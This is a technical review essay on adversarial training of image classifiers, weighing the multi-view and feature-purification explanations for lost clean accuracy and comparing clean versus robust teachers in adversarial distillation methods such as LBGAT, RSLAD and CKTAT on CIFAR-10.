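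The assumption that a new view has a large mixture is also doubtful. Allen-Zhu and Li analyse adversarial training that starts from a clean-trained network, which already has its features and their mixtures. When adversarial training starts from random weights, as it usually does, they expect it to avoid learning the mixtures rather than learn and then remove them. In their account of clean training, too, a neuron settles on its feature before it accumulates the mixture. A newly learned view should therefore have a smaller mixture than an old one, but Zhou and Pei assume it has a larger one.

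The original theory also doesn't support a mixture as strong as the one in the example, where an attack on the headlights' mixture has 2.4 times the effect of the headlights themselves. In the earlier numerical illustration of feature purification, an attack on one neuron's mixture had only a seventh of the effect of the neuron's own feature. That attack worked because the contributions of many features partly cancelled, whereas two views of a car both add to the score for "car" and so don't cancel.

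The perturbation in that illustration would have to be about 17 times as long to make one neuron's mixture outweigh its feature by a factor of 2.4. That is nearly five times the length that would fool a network with no mixtures. These ratios are rough because the illustration ignores constants, but they suggest that the two theories are harder to reconcile than the inequality implies.

The symbols changed meaning when Zhou and Pei combined the theories. In the formula for the dense mixture, they define $k$ as the number of image classes, but in the original it is roughly the number of features active in one input. In the original formula, the effect of an attack is also proportional to the size of the perturbation, which doesn't appear in Zhou and Pei's inequality unless it is part of $k_1$ and $k_2$. They chose the constants for illustration and didn't measure any of them in a trained network,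 so we can't use the inequality to predict whether a network would miss views at a perturbation size of 8/255 and learn them at 2/255.

One test is to start adversarial training from a clean-trained network. If the network already has the views that adversarial training would miss, this should recover much of the lost clean accuracy. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment at 8/255, starting from a clean-trained network recovered only two of the 22 points of clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. Zhou and Pei's training method includes the same step, and removing it lowered clean accuracy from 83.45% to 82.50% and accuracy under PGD from 56.80% to 55.72%.

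Adversarial training might erase the second view again, so these small gains don't rule out the explanation. But they fit best with missing views being a minor cause, and Zhou and Pei say only that the loss "partly stems" from features that are difficult to learn.

### Rare images can harm common ones

The inequality describes a conflict between two groups of images, in which fitting the smaller group raises the larger group's error under attack. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found a conflict of this kind in CIFAR-100. The paper sorted the training images by how much a network's chance of classifying an image correctly drops when that image is left out of training. Images with a drop of more than 15 percentage points, about 40% of the training set, were called atypical, and those with a drop of less than two points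 were called typical.

They then adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on all the typical images plus either none, a fifth or all of the atypical ones, and tested the networks on typical images.

| Atypical images in training | Clean accuracy on typical images | Robust accuracy on typical images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 52% |
| All | 85% | 44% |

More training data made the networks worse under adversarial training but not under clean training. This is the best evidence that adversarial training involves a conflict like the one Zhou and Pei describe.

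However, the details differ from Zhou and Pei's account. The networks fitted almost all of the atypical images without an attack and about 80% under attack, so they did not ignore them. Clean accuracy on similar test images gradually rose to nearly 40%, although robust accuracy stayed at about 10%. The atypical images also lowered clean accuracy on typical ones by seven points, whereas in their argument a second view harms multi-view samples only under attack.

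Xu and colleagues suggest a different cause, which is that some atypical images resemble another class. For example, one image of a plate in CIFAR-100 looks very like an apple, and a network that learns to call it a plate may confuse real apples with plates. As evidence, they report that the average "cosine distance" between typical images of different classes, measured in the last hidden layer, fell from 0.66 to 0.59 when they added the atypical images. But the formula they print is for cosine similarity, and if the reported numbers are similarities, the fall would mean the network separated the classes better.

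### Do adversarially trained networks have fewer features?

Zhou and Pei also tried to show the missing features directly, by visualising what networks had learned on CIFAR-10. They compared ordinary PGD adversarial training, TRADES, and their own method, CKTAT. They report that CKTAT learned the largest number of discriminative features, followed by TRADES, and that ordinary adversarial training learned far fewer.

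This comparison can't establish that adversarial training misses views that clean training finds, because all three networks in it are adversarially trained. Zhou and Pei also don't count the features or test whether any of them is enough to identify a class. Ordinary adversarial training supposedly learned far fewer features than TRADES, yet in their own results it has higher clean accuracy, 83.92% compared with 82.40%.

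Adding a cleanly trained network might not have helped, because it could detect more views and still appear to detect fewer. Researchers often visualise a neuron's feature by starting from a random image and repeatedly adjusting it to increase the neuron's response. Allen-Zhu and Li found that this produces recognisable patterns for the deeper layers of adversarially trained networks but not cleanly trained ones. They attribute the difference to the dense mixtures, which look meaningless to a person.

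*The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) reports a measurement that seems to contradict Zhou and Pei's claim. In the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18, 12 directions accounted for 95% of the variation after clean training, compared with 143 after adversarial training. This doesn't show that the adversarially trained network had learned more views, because a network that maps every car to nearly the same output needs few directions, however many views of a car it can detect.

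Adversarial training did reduce the number of features that a small artificial network kept. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* trained the network to reconstruct inputs with 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak. In all four settings, adversarial training made the network drop every weak feature and keep every strong one, while clean training kept all 100 in two of the settings. The loss of the weak features is unsurprising because the attacker's budget was more than four times the maximum strength of a weak feature. In Zhou and Pei's argument, the missing view is as strong as the one the network learns, so this experiment doesn't support their argument.

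A network might also learn useful features during adversarial training and later lose them. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) studies features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. It measures how much each feature in the last hidden layer contributes to each class's score on attacked images, then how similar these contributions are between classes. Greater similarity means the network relies more on shared features.

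In a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, the similarity rose until epoch 108, when robust test accuracy peaked. Both then fell, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. This late decline in robust test accuracy is called robust overfitting. Heat maps of one car show that the network relied on the whole car, including a wheel, at the peak, but only on the roof at the end of training.

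Wei and colleagues attribute this to hard labels. A wheel raises the scores for both "car" and "truck", and the higher "truck" score adds to the loss when the label gives "car" all the probability. Early in training, the wheel still helps because it rules out cats and frogs. Later, the network can lower its training loss further by relying on features that only cars have. Soft labels can give "truck" some probability, and networks trained with them kept their shared features until the end of training.

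This account differs from Zhou and Pei's in its timing. If unpurified mixtures were the obstacle, a feature should be hardest to learn early on and become easier as training removes its mixture. Wei and colleagues instead observed that shared features increased first and declined later. However, the two accounts concern somewhat different features. A wheel that could belong to a car or a truck isn't enough to identify either, so it isn't a view by itself. A late loss of shared features also can't explain the whole drop in clean accuracy, because networks saved at their robust peak are already less accurate on clean images than cleanly trained ones.

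## Why do studies disagree about using a clean model to guide adversarial training?

If adversarial training misses views that clean training finds, a cleanly trained network might supply them through its predictions. LBGAT and LTD use a clean network this way, and their papers report gains in both clean and robust accuracy. ARD, IAD and RSLAD use a robust teacher instead, and the ARD and RSLAD papers report that a clean teacher makes the student less robust. All five methods date from 2019 to 2022, and newer defences score far higher, but recent work still builds on RSLAD's loss, including *ProARD* (2025), which trains robust students of many sizes at once.

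### What the student has to match

Each method trains the student on attacked images, but the targets come from predictions for the original images, which a clean teacher usually classifies correctly.

| Method | Teacher | Target on attacked images | Target on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBGAT | clean, trained alongside the student | teacher's raw scores | none |
| LTD | clean | student's own prediction for the clean image | teacher's softened prediction |
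| ARD | robust | teacher's softened prediction | true label, or none |
| IAD | robust | mix of the teacher's and the student's own predictions | none |
| RSLAD | robust | teacher's prediction | teacher's prediction |

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, introduced LBGAT. Write $S$ for the student's raw class scores, $T$ for the teacher's, $x$ for an image and $x'$ for its attacked version. The two networks train together on the loss

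$$\|S(x') - T(x)\|^2 + \mathrm{CE}\big(T(x),\, y\big),$$

where the first term is a mean squared error and CE is the cross-entropy against the true label $y$. The first term trains both networks, so the clean network also moves towards scores that the student can reach. It is therefore not quite an ordinary clean network. It is also the smaller of the two, a ResNet-18 that guides a WideResNet-34-10 (34 layers, ten times the standard width).

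LTD (Chen and Lee, 2021) is close to TRADES. One term of its loss compares the student's prediction for the clean image with the teacher's softened prediction, whereas TRADES uses the hard label. The other term penalises changes in the student's prediction under attack.

Cui and colleagues argue that a clean network has learned which classes resemble each other, so it might mistake a dog for a cat but not for a truck. Chen and Lee argue that hard labels are inaccurate for ambiguous images. Neither paper mentions views.

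Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, introduced ARD with the loss

$$\alpha\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^\tau(x'),\,T^\tau(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S^\tau(x),\,y\big).$$

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $\alpha$ is usually set to 1, which removes the second term. ARD divides both networks' scores by $\tau$, so a student that matches the teacher perfectly has the same raw scores and the same confidence. LTD divides only the teacher's scores, so the student learns to be less confident than the teacher.

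Chen and Lee chose this to avoid a known failure of defensive distillation, an early defence that trained the student at a high temperature and then tested it at a temperature of 1. The change in temperature inflated the student's scores until the gradient almost vanished, which stopped gradient-based attacks without making the network robust.

*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced RSLAD, which doesn't use the true label. Even the attack is designed to move the student away from the teacher's prediction instead of the label. The paper also describes the loss for IAD, which gives the teacher's prediction more weight when the teacher assigns the correct class a high probability on the attacked image, and otherwise relies on the student's own prediction for the clean image.

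### What the original papers found

The table shows each paper's results with a clean teacher on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. The baseline is plain adversarial training, except for LTD, where it is TRADES.

| Method and student | Attack | Baseline | Clean teacher | Robust teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBGAT, WideResNet-34-10 | PGD | 86.82 / 52.87 | 87.08 / 56.60 | not tested |
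| LTD, WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 84.92 / 53.08 | 85.63 / 55.09 | clean below 82 |
| ARD, MobileNetV2 | PGD | 80.50 / 46.90 | 84.18 / 44.61 | 79.47 / 50.22 |
| RSLAD, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 83.38 / 45.83 | 85.02 / 42.87 | 83.38 / 51.49 |

The clean teacher raised clean accuracy in all four papers, so their results conflict only on robustness. A robust teacher's effect on clean accuracy was less consistent. In the ARD paper, for instance, the MobileNetV2 student's clean accuracy fell to 79.47% with a ResNet-18 teacher but rose to 82.63% with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher.

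The relevant test of clean teachers in the ARD paper is in an appendix, where Goldblum and colleagues ran ARD with them. Those students lost two to four points of robust accuracy and gained almost four points of clean accuracy. The paper's best-known evidence against clean teachers is a student with 0% robust accuracy. That student trained only on clean images, so its result shows that a clean teacher can't replace adversarial training, which nobody in this dispute proposes.

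The gains in robustness from clean teachers are also smaller than they first appear. When Cui and colleagues compared a version of LBGAT with TRADES, its robust accuracy was 0.94 points higher under PGD but only 0.22 points higher under AutoAttack. The benefit was mainly in clean accuracy, which rose even more on CIFAR-100, by 13.5 points.

Part of LTD's gain may come from the training recipe. Chen and Lee note that networks trained on CIFAR-10 are so confident that their predictions are close to hard labels. LTD at a temperature of 1 should therefore behave much like TRADES, but its robust accuracy was 54.38%, compared with 53.08% for TRADES on the RobustBench leaderboard. This difference accounts for 1.3 of the 2.0 points LTD gained at its best temperature.

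Studies also differ in which image the teacher labels. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) compares RSLAD with a method in which the teacher labels the attacked image. When students relied mostly on a clean teacher's labels, those trained with that method lost all their robustness, but those trained with RSLAD did not. Although RSLAD was designed for robust teachers, clean teachers had similar effects under its loss. With either kind, the teacher's labels raised robustness and the true labels raised clean accuracy.

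### Is the student too small?

The studies that favour clean teachers also used much larger students. Goldblum and colleagues count about 46 million parameters in a WideResNet-34-10, 11 million in a ResNet-18 and 2.3 million in a MobileNetV2. Zhou and Pei propose that this difference in size explains the disagreement. They suggest that a clean network's predictions are good targets because they reflect more views, but that a small student can't learn to match them under attack. A large robust teacher has learned fewer views than a clean one, so its predictions are easier to match.

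To test this, they gave all five methods a clean teacher and trained students of two sizes on CIFAR-10. The table shows their results, with the change from plain adversarial training in brackets.

| Method | WideResNet-34-10, clean | WideResNet-34-10, PGD | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.84% | 56.83% | 83.92% | 51.71% |
| ARD | 88.84% (+2.0) | 58.22% (+1.4) | 80.11% (−3.8) | 48.60% (−3.1) |
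| IAD | 87.65% (+0.8) | 60.65% (+3.8) | 79.82% (−4.1) | 49.71% (−2.0) |
| RSLAD | 87.91% (+1.1) | 60.46% (+3.6) | 86.93% (+3.0) | 46.00% (−5.7) |
| LTD | 84.42% (−2.4) | 58.80% (+2.0) | 80.85% (−3.1) | 50.80% (−0.9) |
| LBGAT | 88.70% (+1.9) | 59.64% (+2.8) | 77.85% (−6.1) | 45.80% (−5.9) |

All five methods gained robust accuracy on the large network and lost it on the small one. Zhou and Pei say that clean accuracy follows the same pattern, but there are two exceptions. RSLAD gained clean accuracy on the small network, and LTD lost it on the large one.

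Both exceptions probably have more to do with the loss functions than with capacity. LTD includes the same kind of consistency term as TRADES, which tends to lower clean accuracy, so TRADES would be a fairer baseline for it. RSLAD uses a temperature of 1, at which a clean teacher's predictions are almost hard labels. Its loss then reduces to a mixture of clean and adversarial training, and one would expect that to raise clean accuracy and lower robustness, as it did on ResNet-18. (This doesn't explain why RSLAD gained robustness on the larger network.)

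I would be more confident in the pattern if the numbers were more stable. Zhou and Pei report no repeated runs, and their paper gives two different results for LBGAT on ResNet-18. Its accuracy is 77.85% on clean images and 45.80% under PGD in this experiment, but 78.93% and 49.57% in a later comparison. The difference of 3.8 points under PGD is as large as the biggest robustness gain on WideResNet. They also tested these students only with PGD, and they don't say which clean teachers they used, so the teacher may have changed size along with the student.

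The older results fit the capacity explanation only partly. MobileNetV2 is much smaller than ResNet-18, so a clean teacher should have hurt it even more. But with ARD it gained almost four points of clean accuracy in Goldblum and colleagues' experiment, while ResNet-18 lost almost four in Zhou and Pei's. Zi and colleagues' ResNet-18 also gained clean accuracy from a clean teacher. A clean teacher made small students less robust in all three papers, but two of them found a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy rather than a loss of both.

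The general idea that a teacher can be too complex for its student has better support. Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with six robust teachers of increasing size. The student's robustness rose with teacher size up to a WideResNet-34-10 and then fell, although the larger teachers were themselves more robust. These results don't show whether the student's difficulty with larger teachers comes from views.

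### CKTAT

Zhou and Pei's own method, CKTAT, tries to make a clean teacher's predictions easier to learn. It first trains a network on clean images and copies it. The copy becomes the student, and trains on attacked images with the loss

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T^\tau(x),\,S(x')\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x),\,S(x')\big).$$

The first term matches the student's prediction under attack to the teacher's softened prediction for the clean image. As in LTD, the temperature applies only to the teacher. The second term is a consistency term like the one in TRADES, with weight $\beta$, normally 6.

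With $\beta = 0$, CKTAT is plain adversarial training with a clean start and softened clean predictions in place of hard labels. It reached 86.54% clean accuracy and 50.01% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 83.92% and 43.77% for plain adversarial training. With $\beta = 6$, accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 51.87%, but clean accuracy fell to 83.45%, slightly below plain adversarial training. A clean teacher can therefore help a small student, depending on how the method uses it.

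The ablations give some indication of what helps.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, for comparison | 82.40% | 53.84% |
| CKTAT without the teacher term | 82.20% | 55.34% |
| CKTAT without the clean start | 82.50% | 55.72% |
| CKTAT at temperature 1 | 81.64% | 53.40% |
| CKTAT at temperature 5 | 83.45% | 56.81% |

Removing the teacher's predictions lowers clean accuracy by only about 1.3 points and accuracy under PGD by about 1.5, so most of the performance doesn't depend on them. It isn't clear what replaced them. The remaining loss term requires only that the network make the same prediction on clean and attacked images, which it could do by giving every image the same output. Presumably the hard labels replaced the teacher's predictions, in which case this version is TRADES initialized from a clean model.

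At a temperature of 1, the student was less accurate on both clean and attacked images than the version without the teacher term. Accuracy under PGD improved by 3.4 points as the temperature rose to 5, and fell slightly at 6. LTD's robust accuracy was also highest at 5. It was zero at 15, which Chen and Lee attribute to the same hidden gradients that undermined defensive distillation.

### Views or softer targets?

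A higher temperature makes the label softer, which might help for reasons unrelated to views. But the multi-view hypothesis also predicts that temperature matters. In Allen-Zhu and Li's account, a student learns a missing view of cats from the small "cat" probability that the teacher gives to certain cars. If that probability is nearly zero, the student can learn almost nothing from it, and a higher temperature raises it enough to be useful. So the temperature results don't favour either explanation.

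Shuffling the probabilities of the wrong classes while keeping each label equally soft could separate the two explanations. If the student benefits from learning views, shuffling should remove the benefit, because the "cat" probability would no longer go with images that show a trace of a cat. If softness is enough, the student should do about as well as it does with unshuffled labels. Zhou and Pei didn't run this control.

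The closest thing to it is an experiment by Zi and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18 with RSLAD on three kinds of soft label. One kind came from label smoothing, which moves a fixed amount of probability from the correct class to the others in the same way for every image, so these labels contain no information about the views in an image.

| Labels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
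|---|---|---|
| Clean teacher | 85.02% | 42.87% |
| Label smoothing | 85.67% | 47.88% |
| Robust teacher | 83.38% | 51.49% |

Label smoothing beat the clean teacher by five points under AutoAttack and had slightly higher clean accuracy. It also beat plain adversarial training by about two points on both measures, so some of the benefit of soft labels doesn't depend on a teacher. The comparison puts the clean teacher at a slight disadvantage, because its predictions at a temperature of 1 were sharper than the smoothed labels. A clean teacher at a temperature of 5 might have done better, but we would need to know whether it beats equally soft labels that contain no information from a teacher.

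CKTAT is also an awkward test of the hypothesis because the student starts as a copy of the teacher, so it already has every view the teacher could pass on. The teacher's labels can at most keep adversarial training from erasing those views. If they mainly did this, one might expect the clean start and the labels to matter most for clean accuracy, since a missing view causes errors on clean images. But relative to TRADES, the clean start alone changed clean accuracy by −0.2 points and the labels alone by +0.1, while each raised accuracy under PGD by one and a half to two points. Clean accuracy rose by about one point only when the two were combined. Differences this small aren't conclusive from single runs, but they give little sign that views were transferred.

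In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, a single clean network learns about half of the views, while an ensemble would have nearly all of them. If students need views, an ensemble of clean networks should be a much better teacher than one clean network. Cui and colleagues come closest to testing this. In one version of their method, they used two clean networks of different architectures as a fixed teacher, and the student reached 89.00% clean accuracy and 55.40% under PGD. With LBGAT, which uses a single ResNet-18 as the teacher, clean accuracy was lower (87.08%) but accuracy under PGD was higher (56.60%). The multi-view hypothesis predicts the higher clean accuracy with two networks, but the two versions also differ in teacher size and in whether the teacher trains alongside the student.

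### Clean epochs first

A simpler method uses no teacher and starts with clean training before switching to adversarial training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Ignition Phase* on several datasets and architectures. They report higher clean accuracy and equal or better robustness than adversarial training from the start, with 8% to 25% less computation. The saving comes from the clean epochs, which don't need attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an adversarial epoch with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a clean one. If that ratio applies here, roughly a tenth to a quarter of the epochs were clean.

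Wang and colleagues kept the total number of epochs fixed, so extra training doesn't explain their gain, though it might explain the similar gain in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment.

They suggest that clean training gives the network better features to start from, which would fit both the multi-view hypothesis and feature purification. Their theoretical argument is less convincing because it assumes that the network's final error under attack is no higher than its average error over all rounds of training. Early rounds that use clean images have low errors, which pull the average down, so the final error could easily be higher than the average.

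### Clean teachers in certified training

Certified training aims for a stronger guarantee than ordinary adversarial training. It produces networks for which an algorithm can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adds distillation to this kind of training, and matches the networks' internal features instead of their predictions. In the ideal version, the loss is

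$$\max_{x'}\ \|h(x') - h^t(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ and $h^t$ are the outputs of the student's and the teacher's last hidden layers, and $x'$ ranges over every allowed perturbation of $x$. This maximum is too expensive to compute. The practical loss combines the features under one attack with upper and lower bounds on what each feature could become.

De Palma found that adversarially trained teachers significantly improved the trade-off between certified robustness and clean accuracy, and that the teacher's own robustness was essential. This is evidence against using clean teachers. A small student can't fully explain the result, because the teacher and student had the same architecture. Zhou and Pei could reply that clean features are still too difficult for the student, because requiring a proof of robustness restricts what it can represent.

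Another possible reason, which also applies to ordinary adversarial training, is that some of a clean network's views may be fragile. If an attack erases such a view, a student that sees only the attacked image can't reproduce the teacher's response to it. Zhou and Pei treat the clean teacher's extra views as hard to learn but still learnable under attack. If many of them are fragile, a larger student or a higher temperature won't make those views learnable. De Palma's loss would be especially sensitive to fragile views because it requires the student to keep every feature stable over the whole range of perturbations.

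### Subtracting the clean gradient

A proposal from October 2026 goes in the opposite direction and subtracts clean training from adversarial training. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, compute three gradients for each batch of images:

- the gradient of the loss on clean images;
- the gradient on attacked images;
- the gradient on attacked images after a small, harmful change to the weights, a technique called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP).

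They try a small step along each of the three gradients and measure how it changes the margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest wrong score) on attacked images. They then choose the combination of gradients that should improve the margins most. The coefficients must add up to 1 but may be negative, and a radius $R$ limits how extreme they can be.

The method soon settled on a negative coefficient for the clean gradient. With $R = 0.8$, the coefficient was negative in 58.4% of batches in the first epoch, and this share quickly approached 100%. To test whether the sign mattered, Ye and colleagues fixed the clean coefficient and let the method set the other two. The table shows averages over three seeds for a WideResNet-28-4 on CIFAR-10.

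| Clean coefficient | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.91% | 55.53% |
| 0 | 83.27% | 56.44% |
| −0.1 | 81.81% | 57.12% |
| −0.2 | 81.17% | 57.40% |

Subtracting the clean gradient made the network more robust to PGD and less accurate on clean images. But this experiment used $R = 1$ and didn't test against AutoAttack. In the main comparison at the same radius, the full method beat AWP alone under PGD (58.95% against 56.48%) but was slightly worse under AutoAttack (50.71% against 51.07%). Some of the extra robustness in the table may therefore be specific to PGD.

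The gains held up better at the smaller radius of 0.8. On CIFAR-100, the method improved on AWP by 3.8 points in clean accuracy and 1.75 points under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy can rise even though the method subtracts the clean gradient, because the gradients on attacked images also contain much of what the network would learn from clean ones. The combined update therefore still pointed towards a better fit to clean images, and late in training at this radius it did so in every batch.

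Feature purification offers a way to understand the subtraction. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two gradients, with coefficients of 1.2 and −0.2. Then

$$1.2\,g_{\text{adv}} - 0.2\,g_{\text{clean}} = g_{\text{adv}} + 0.2\,(g_{\text{adv}} - g_{\text{clean}}),$$

so the update exaggerates whatever the perturbation changed. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the clean part of an image adds to the dense mixture and the perturbation removes it. In the earlier numerical example, these contributions were 1 and −4, for a total of −3. With the subtraction, the total becomes $1.2 \times (-3) - 0.2 \times 1 = -3.8$, the same as for a perturbation 20% larger. On this reading, subtracting the clean gradient is similar to training against a somewhat stronger attack, which would also tend to raise robustness and lower clean accuracy.

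The result doesn't contradict the studies in which a clean teacher helped. ExGrad subtracts the gradient of a hard-label loss on clean images, whereas LBGAT and CKTAT use a clean network's predictions as targets on attacked images. A network could benefit both from softer, more informative targets and from less direct fitting of clean images. Ye and colleagues say their results are not evidence that fitting clean images is harmful in general.

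## Is it missing views or the teacher's confidence that decides the result?

Zhou and Pei trace the failures of clean teachers to views that a small student can't learn. But some of the most robust teachers fail too. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, distilled 15 robust networks from RobustBench into a ResNet-18, using six methods for each. The most robust teacher has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its students averaged 43.17%. The students of a much less robust teacher, with 56.94% accuracy, averaged 51.87%. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher reached 46.46%.

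The teacher's size doesn't explain these results. Four of the teachers were WideResNet-28-10s with the same number of parameters, yet their students' averages ranged from 41.81% to 48.50%. Another teacher was itself a ResNet-18, and its students averaged only 45.37%.

The worst students all showed severe robust overfitting, which typically began soon after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 of 200. Under RSLAD, robust test accuracy declined by 0.15 points with the teacher that produced the best students and by 5.44 points with the most robust teacher.

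*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, a later paper by the same researchers presented at ICML in 2026, attributes the result to the teacher's confidence. Some training images are too hard for the student to classify correctly under attack, and a teacher that labels them confidently leads the student to memorise them.

### Attacks that don't move the teacher

Lee and Chung had first looked for the cause in how the teacher responds to attacks on the student. They call a training image a transferable adversarial sample if the student's perturbation $\delta_S$ affects the teacher much as the teacher's own worst perturbation $\delta_T$ would. Writing $f_T$ for the teacher's predicted probabilities, the condition is

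$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,f_T(x)\big) \;\geq\; \mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,f_T(x+\delta_T)\big).$$

The teacher's prediction under the student's attack is closer to its prediction under its own attack than to its prediction for the clean image.

The share of such images was 98% for the teacher that produced the best students and 20% for the most robust teacher. With the most robust teacher, Lee and Chung trained a student on all 50,000 images for 90 epochs and then continued with only the 4,839 transferable ones. This student reached 44.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.42% for one that kept the full training set, so the other 45,161 images added very little robustness after epoch 90.

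The ineffective teachers stay very confident under the student's attack on the images that don't transfer. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* treats the shortage of transferable samples as a symptom and looks for a cause in the training images.

### Training images that every network gets wrong

To find these images, the researchers trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using ten random seeds for each of six training methods (plain adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with four different robust teachers). They then attacked every training image with ten steps of PGD, testing each network at the epoch when its robust test accuracy was highest. The images that all 60 networks misclassified form the robustly unlearnable set for that architecture.

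The last column of the table gives the size of this set. Each other column counts the images that all ten seeds misclassified under one method. "Chen" is a network that Chen and Lee trained with LTD.

| Architecture | Plain adversarial training | ARD with Chen as teacher | All 60 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 13,898 | 11,926 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 8,360 | 10,464 | 5,217 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2,816 | 9,744 | 1,697 |
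| WideResNet-34-10 | 2,608 | 9,682 | 1,559 |

(The paper gives the same count of 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100, so one of the two is probably a copying error.)

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* concludes that larger networks can represent robust features that smaller ones can't, but memorisation could also explain the results in the table. With plain adversarial training, the count falls by more than 80% from the smallest network to the largest, but with Chen as teacher it falls by less than 20%. Larger networks may have memorised more of the training set by the time they reach their peak, when the labels encourage it. Chen's labels encourage it less, so fewer of the difficult images are correctly classified. We can't use these counts to distinguish what a network is able to learn from what it has memorised.

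The unlearnable set also depends on the strength of the attack. For ResNet-18, it contains 38 images at a budget of 2/255 and 7,865 at 10/255. Networks can learn nearly all of these images against a weak enough attack, so mislabelling or corruption alone doesn't explain why they are unlearnable against stronger ones.

### A feature the student cannot detect

The theory reduces this situation to two robust features, $u$ and $v$, and two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each image is a list of patches. One patch contains the signal, and the rest contain random noise. The signal is $\alpha y u$ in a learnable image and $\alpha y v$ in an unlearnable one. The student is a two-layer network whose weights have no component along $v$, so it can learn $u$ but receives no information from $v$.

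Both teachers are robust and confident on the learnable images. On the unlearnable images, the "good" teacher gives each class a probability of one half, while the "bad" teacher detects $v$ and labels them confidently and correctly. The "bad" teacher is the better classifier and is called bad only because it is bad for this student.

The difference between them follows from the gradient of the distillation loss. Let $q$ be the probability that the teacher gives to the correct class, and $p$ the probability that the student gives to it under attack. Each image pushes up the student's score for the correct class in proportion to

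$$q - p.$$

A hard label has $q = 1$, which gives the factor $1 - p$ from the multi-view model. On learnable images, both teachers have $q$ close to 1, and as the student learns $u$, $p$ rises and the push fades.

On an unlearnable image, the student starts with $p$ close to one half, and learning $u$ doesn't change that. With the good teacher, the push is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, so the student learns nothing from the image. With the bad teacher, the push is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and it stays there until the student starts to fit the image using the noise in the other patches, which is all it has left to use.

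Memorising this noise makes the student vulnerable to attack on new images. The attacker's budget is larger than the typical size of the noise, so an attacker can add the memorised pattern to an unrelated image, with the sign that favours the wrong class. The student's response to the pattern can then outweigh its response to $u$.

One theorem covers adversarial training with hard labels. If every training image is learnable, the network learns $u$, its response to noise stays at its initial level, and its robust test error approaches zero. If a few training images are unlearnable, the network still learns $u$ but also memorises noise, and its robust test error is at least about one half. That error is measured only on new learnable images, so a few unlearnable training images make the network much less robust even on images it would otherwise classify well.

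The other theorem gives the same two outcomes for distillation when unlearnable images are present. With the good teacher, the student's robust test error approaches zero. The proof covers only a limited training time, though this is longer than the student would need to memorise noise under the bad teacher. With the bad teacher, the error is again at least about one half, because confident soft labels produce nearly the same gradients as hard labels.

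The result depends largely on two assumptions. First, the student cannot detect $v$. The researchers impose this directly, and it doesn't come from a shortage of neurons, since their simulated student had 80 neurons and only two features to detect. Second, the attacker can change only the signal patch during training but every patch at test time. This restriction arguably makes failure more likely, because the student never trains against the attack that defeats it. The researchers, however, argue that failure in such an idealised setting must come from the teacher's labels.

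### Robust overfitting without unlearnable images

Unlearnable images aren't the only possible cause of robust overfitting. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, had already proved a similar result for data in which every image contains the same learnable feature. In their model, the attack can remove almost all of that feature. Training goes through three phases:

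1. The network's response to the feature grows quickly, until it can classify clean images.
2. The growth nearly stops, because so little of the feature survives the attack.
3. The loss on attacked images is still high, so the network memorises the noise in every training image.

The resulting network has almost no errors on clean test images or attacked training images, but it misclassifies at least about half of attacked test images. In a simulation with 20 training images, its robust accuracy was 100% on training images and 17.5% on test images, and its clean accuracy on test images was 98.5%.

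The two theories differ mainly in how much signal the attack leaves. In Lee and Chung's model, the feature $u$ survives the attack, so only the images without it cause problems. In Li and Li's model, the attack makes every image nearly unlearnable. On CIFAR-10, the unlearnable set grows from 38 images to 7,865 as the attack budget rises, which suggests that the dataset lies somewhere between these cases.

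Li and Li also explain the effect of network size differently. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of parameters a robust classifier needs grows exponentially with the size of the input. A network that classifies clean images well and memorises its attacked training images needs far fewer. When they made a WideResNet-34 ten times as wide, its robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 64% to 99.6%. This fits the suspicion that larger networks have smaller unlearnable sets partly because they memorise more.

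### Do unlearnable images cause the damage?

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* tests this by replacing up to 20% of the learnable CIFAR-10 images in a training set with unlearnable ones. The gap between a ResNet-18's robust training and test accuracy widened as the share of unlearnable images grew, both with plain adversarial training and with a confident robust teacher. With Chen as the teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable even with 20% unlearnable images, and robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, as expected if the student left some of the hard images unlearned.

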